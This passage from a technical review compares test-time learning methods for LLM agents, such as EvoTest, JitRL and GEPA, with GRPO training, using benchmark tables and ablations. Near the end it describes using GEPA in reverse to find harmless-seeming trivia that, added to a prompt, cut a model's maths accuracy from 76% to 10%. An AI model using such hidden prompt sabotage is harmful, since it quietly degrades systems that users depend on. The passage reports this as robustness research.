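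- **Memory:** It records each situation and action that raised the score. If the actor later meets the same situation, the program suggests that action.
- **Settings:** It can raise the temperature if the actor kept repeating itself, or lower it if the actor strayed from a good plan.
- **Tool routines:** It rewrites a short Python function that summarises the actor's progress, and the rule for when to consult the memory.

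The program then chooses the configuration with the highest value of

average score + β √(log N / (1 + n)),

where n is the number of times it has tried that configuration, N is the number of episodes so far, and β sets how much it favours configurations it has rarely tried. Suppose β = 10 and an old configuration has averaged 20 points over four of nine episodes, while a new one scored 24 in its only episode. Their values are 26.6 and 34.5, so the program tries the new one again. If it now scores 2, its average drops to 13 and its value to 21.8, and the program returns to the old one. (The written formula includes only the latest configuration and its proposed successors. He and colleagues' diagram includes all earlier configurations, which the program would need in order to go back like this.)

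In the game Library, the agent has to get a biography from a locked room. Its first prompt was "Explore systematically and examine objects to make progress." After one episode, the prompt included instructions for exchanging an ID card for the key. By episode 11, it also included an instruction to ask a technician about the security gates, which makes him leave the computer lab. By episode 49, it was a list of steps worth 24 points, with a warning that the gates cause an endless loop of clarifying questions.

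### Scores on the games

The table gives the average J-TTL score over the six games. TextGrad has an LLM criticise the prompt and then edit it, while EvoPrompt mutates and combines a population of prompts. The supervised method trains the model to repeat its own actions from the last episode.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.11 | 0.12 | – |
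| Past transcripts in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.14 | – |
| Reflexion | 0.32 | 0.34 | – |
| TextGrad | 0.31 | 0.33 | – |
| EvoPrompt | 0.34 | 0.36 | – |
| Supervised training | – | – | 0.23 |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.30 |
| EvoTest | 0.47 | 0.50 | – |

EvoTest had the highest score on every game, but most of its lead came from Detective and Library. With Gemini, it scored 0.94 on Detective and 0.77 on Library, while EvoPrompt scored 0.65 and 0.48. On the other four games, EvoTest averaged 0.28 and Reflexion 0.23. EvoTest scored 0.14 on Zork 1, the hardest of the six.

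Rewriting the prompt mattered most to the score on Detective, which fell from 0.94 to 0.52 when He and colleagues left the prompt unchanged. The score fell to 0.68 when they replaced the selection rule with a greedy one, to 0.82 without the memory, to 0.89 without the changes to settings, and to 0.91 without the tool routines.

The evolver's ability also mattered. When Qwen3-8B replaced o3 as the evolver, the Detective score was 0.68. Some of EvoTest's advantage therefore comes from having a strong model analyze a weaker model's games, much as a strong verifier can help a weak terminal agent. Solutions to Zork have also been public for decades, so o3 may have already known some of them.

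### Was the comparison fair to GRPO?

In the main comparison, GRPO updated the weights of Qwen3-32B, a different model from EvoTest's actor, after each episode. He et al. also ran EvoTest with Qwen3-32B as the actor on three games. EvoTest averaged 0.40 and GRPO 0.31, but most of the difference came from Detective, where they scored 0.78 and 0.55. On Balances they scored 0.31 and 0.30. EvoTest still used o3 as its evolver, while GRPO received only the game's points.

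Fifty episodes are also very few for GRPO, which learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If each update used only one episode, the standard formula would always give an advantage of zero. The EvoTest baseline may have used more than one episode per update. Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with He's, also describe their GRPO baseline as updating after each episode, but they count eight attempts per update, or 400 in total.

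Li and colleagues then tried seven GRPO configurations on Zork 1, each with 50 updates of Qwen3-32B:

| Attempts per update | Passes over each batch | Learning rate | Total attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 400 | 25.5 |
| 64 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3,200 | 40.7 |

The higher learning rate alone raised the score by half, so the original baseline was poorly tuned. With both the higher learning rate and 3,200 attempts, GRPO settled near 55 points over the last 20 updates. In the same paper, EvoTest with Gemini averaged 46.8 points over 50 episodes and scored 54 in the last one.

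EvoTest therefore learned from far fewer attempts, 50 instead of 3,200, but well-tuned GRPO eventually played about as well, even with a different model and no help from o3. Needing fewer attempts may be enough reason to choose EvoTest when each attempt is slow or expensive, but it may not be in a cheap simulator.

### From games to websites

EvoTest's large lead on the games did not carry over to WebArena, where Li and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five attempts at each task. EvoTest succeeded on 39.2% of attempts, compared with 35.6% for an agent that learned nothing, 41.1% for Reflexion, and 41.4% for putting past transcripts in the prompt. On the fifth attempt, the three learning methods were within one percentage point of one another.

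When the agents could use only experience from other tasks, EvoTest beat the agent that did not learn on three of the five websites and did worse on two. On the shopping site, its success rate was 18.8%, compared with 23.4% without learning.

Li and colleagues' own method, JitRL, stores states, actions and the rewards that followed. In a similar state, it estimates each candidate action's advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the action did, and multiplies the action's probability by exp(β × advantage). This has the same form as the optimal policy in KL-regularised reinforcement learning, except that a larger β here means a stronger change. If an API returns no token probabilities, JitRL asks the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each action. JitRL succeeded on 47.0% of WebArena attempts.

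They also compared JitRL with WebRL, a reinforcement-learning method for web agents, using Llama 3.1 70B for both. Both methods learned from the same practice tasks and were then tested on 165 new ones, without learning during the test. The untrained model solved 12.7%, JitRL 40.9% and WebRL 46.1%. JitRL's stored experience gave about 85% of the gain from WebRL's training and cost $200 instead of $9,900. With enough practice tasks, training still produced the better agent.

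### GEPA: one prompt for many tasks

EvoTest tunes an agent to one game, whereas *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) looks for prompts that work on new examples of a task. GEPA tries a prompt on three practice examples, then shows an LLM the model's reasoning, tool results and scores, along with written feedback such as a list of failed requirements. The LLM proposes a new prompt, which GEPA tests on the same three examples. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new prompt on a larger validation set.

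A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score could get stuck making small changes to it. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on at least one validation example, unless another prompt makes them redundant. It picks which of these to revise at random, favouring prompts that do best on more examples. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

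Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each task. Scores are percentages.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
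| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks and led by 6 points on average. Nearly all of that lead came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its lead averaged less than a point, and on LiveBench-Math it equaled about one question.

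HotpotQA and HoVer suit written instructions because an agent has to search, read the result and then search for whatever is missing. The evolved HotpotQA prompt included an instruction to search for a related subject mentioned in the first document rather than rephrase the original question. During optimisation, the feedback also listed the documents that the agent had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because mathematical skill is harder to put into a prompt.

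The GRPO baseline was more thorough than the one in EvoTest. Each of its 500 updates used 12 attempts at each of four examples, and Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates. They trained only a small set of added weights, but found a similar gap between GEPA and GRPO when they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer. Still, GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so better training might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues also note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. Their results show that GEPA can beat GRPO at 24,000 attempts, but they don't show whether it would beat GRPO after longer training.

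GEPA also works on closed models. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, and the optimisation for all six tasks cost $86. With Qwen3-8B, it used an average of 3,936 attempts up front, far more than sampling uses for a single task. But best-of-8 needs seven extra attempts for every task, so its extra attempts would reach the same total after about 560 tasks.

### Later results

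Other researchers tested GEPA in 2026, with mixed results. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut the average response time by 30%. A hand-written prompt raised the score by only 2 points. Part of GEPA's gain came from telling the model which answer format the benchmark expected, such as exact values instead of decimals. These results come from a single optimisation run, so another run might find a better or worse prompt.

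The gain is smaller when the starting prompt is already good. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to improve the instructions for an LLM that reviews tool calls. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one part of the benchmark and 2.8 on another, while the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens. The agent's owner pays for the extra tokens in every review.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GEPA never found an instruction that improved on the original when the goal was to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions only as often as people do. GEPA had 1,000 practice prompts, another 1,000 for validation and about 8,000 scored attempts, with GPT-5 mini proposing the revisions. The score showed only whether the model's response and a human's agreed on endorsing the action. Unlike a list of missing documents, a mismatch of this kind may not indicate what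 to change.

Other systems revise more than the prompt. *TTHE* (2026) changes the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Over three runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, this raised the average success rate from 55.1% to 67.8%. On 40 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, still well below what current agents achieve. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) builds a shared library of lessons from earlier problems. On a set of planning tasks, its success rate was 8 points higher than that of one other memory method and 10 points higher than that of another. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) questions whether such systems need a fixed procedure, and lets a frontier model decide what evidence to collect, what to revise and when to stop.

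### When written lessons fail

EvoTest's best prompts are walkthroughs. One late prompt for the game Detective contained an exact sequence of commands for scoring 330 of 360 points. This works because the game never changes, but the commands would be useless in another game. J-TTL doesn't test transfer between games, so its scores measure how quickly an agent learns a single game.

Testing prompts on separate validation examples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. IFBench's final test contains kinds of instruction that don't appear in the practice or validation examples. On that test, with Qwen3-8B, a version of GEPA that also merges successful prompts scored 28.2%, below the original prompt's 36.9%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges. Overfitting to the practice instructions could also explain it, since always revising the best prompt gave only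 30.4%.

A better prompt can also make an agent's behaviour less varied. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA improved Qwen3-8B's play at noughts and crosses, but in 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6. With so little variety, best-of-N would gain little from extra samples. Reinforcement learning can cause the same loss of coverage. The model also still played much worse than the reference player, and the paper concludes that closing the gap would require changing the weights.

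An agent may also ignore a correct lesson. Li and colleagues compared the usual version of JitRL, which uses retrieved experience to change the action probabilities, with a version that put the same experience in the prompt as text. The text version's success rate was 4.0 and 3.1 points lower on the two websites they tested. They suggest that models often overlook or fail to follow instructions in a long prompt.

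Small additions to a prompt can do much more damage. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to find instructions that made GPT-5 mini worse at AIME problems without contradicting the task. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered its accuracy from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it with a number.

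A prompt tuned to one model may therefore lose its value when the provider replaces that model, although some lessons carry over. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini. The HotpotQA prompt kept 28 of 31 points, but the AIME prompt kept only 3 of 10. Advice about where to search seems to depend less on the model than advice about how to reason.

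Changes to the API can also disable part of a configuration. EvoTest adjusts the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't let users set. On Detective, removing all changes to settings lowered the score by only 0.05, so the rest of the method would probably still work. The owner of a closed agent needs to keep a set of test tasks, rerun them after every model change, and pay for a new search if the old prompt no longer helps. An owner who trains an open model can keep the same weights for as long as they like.
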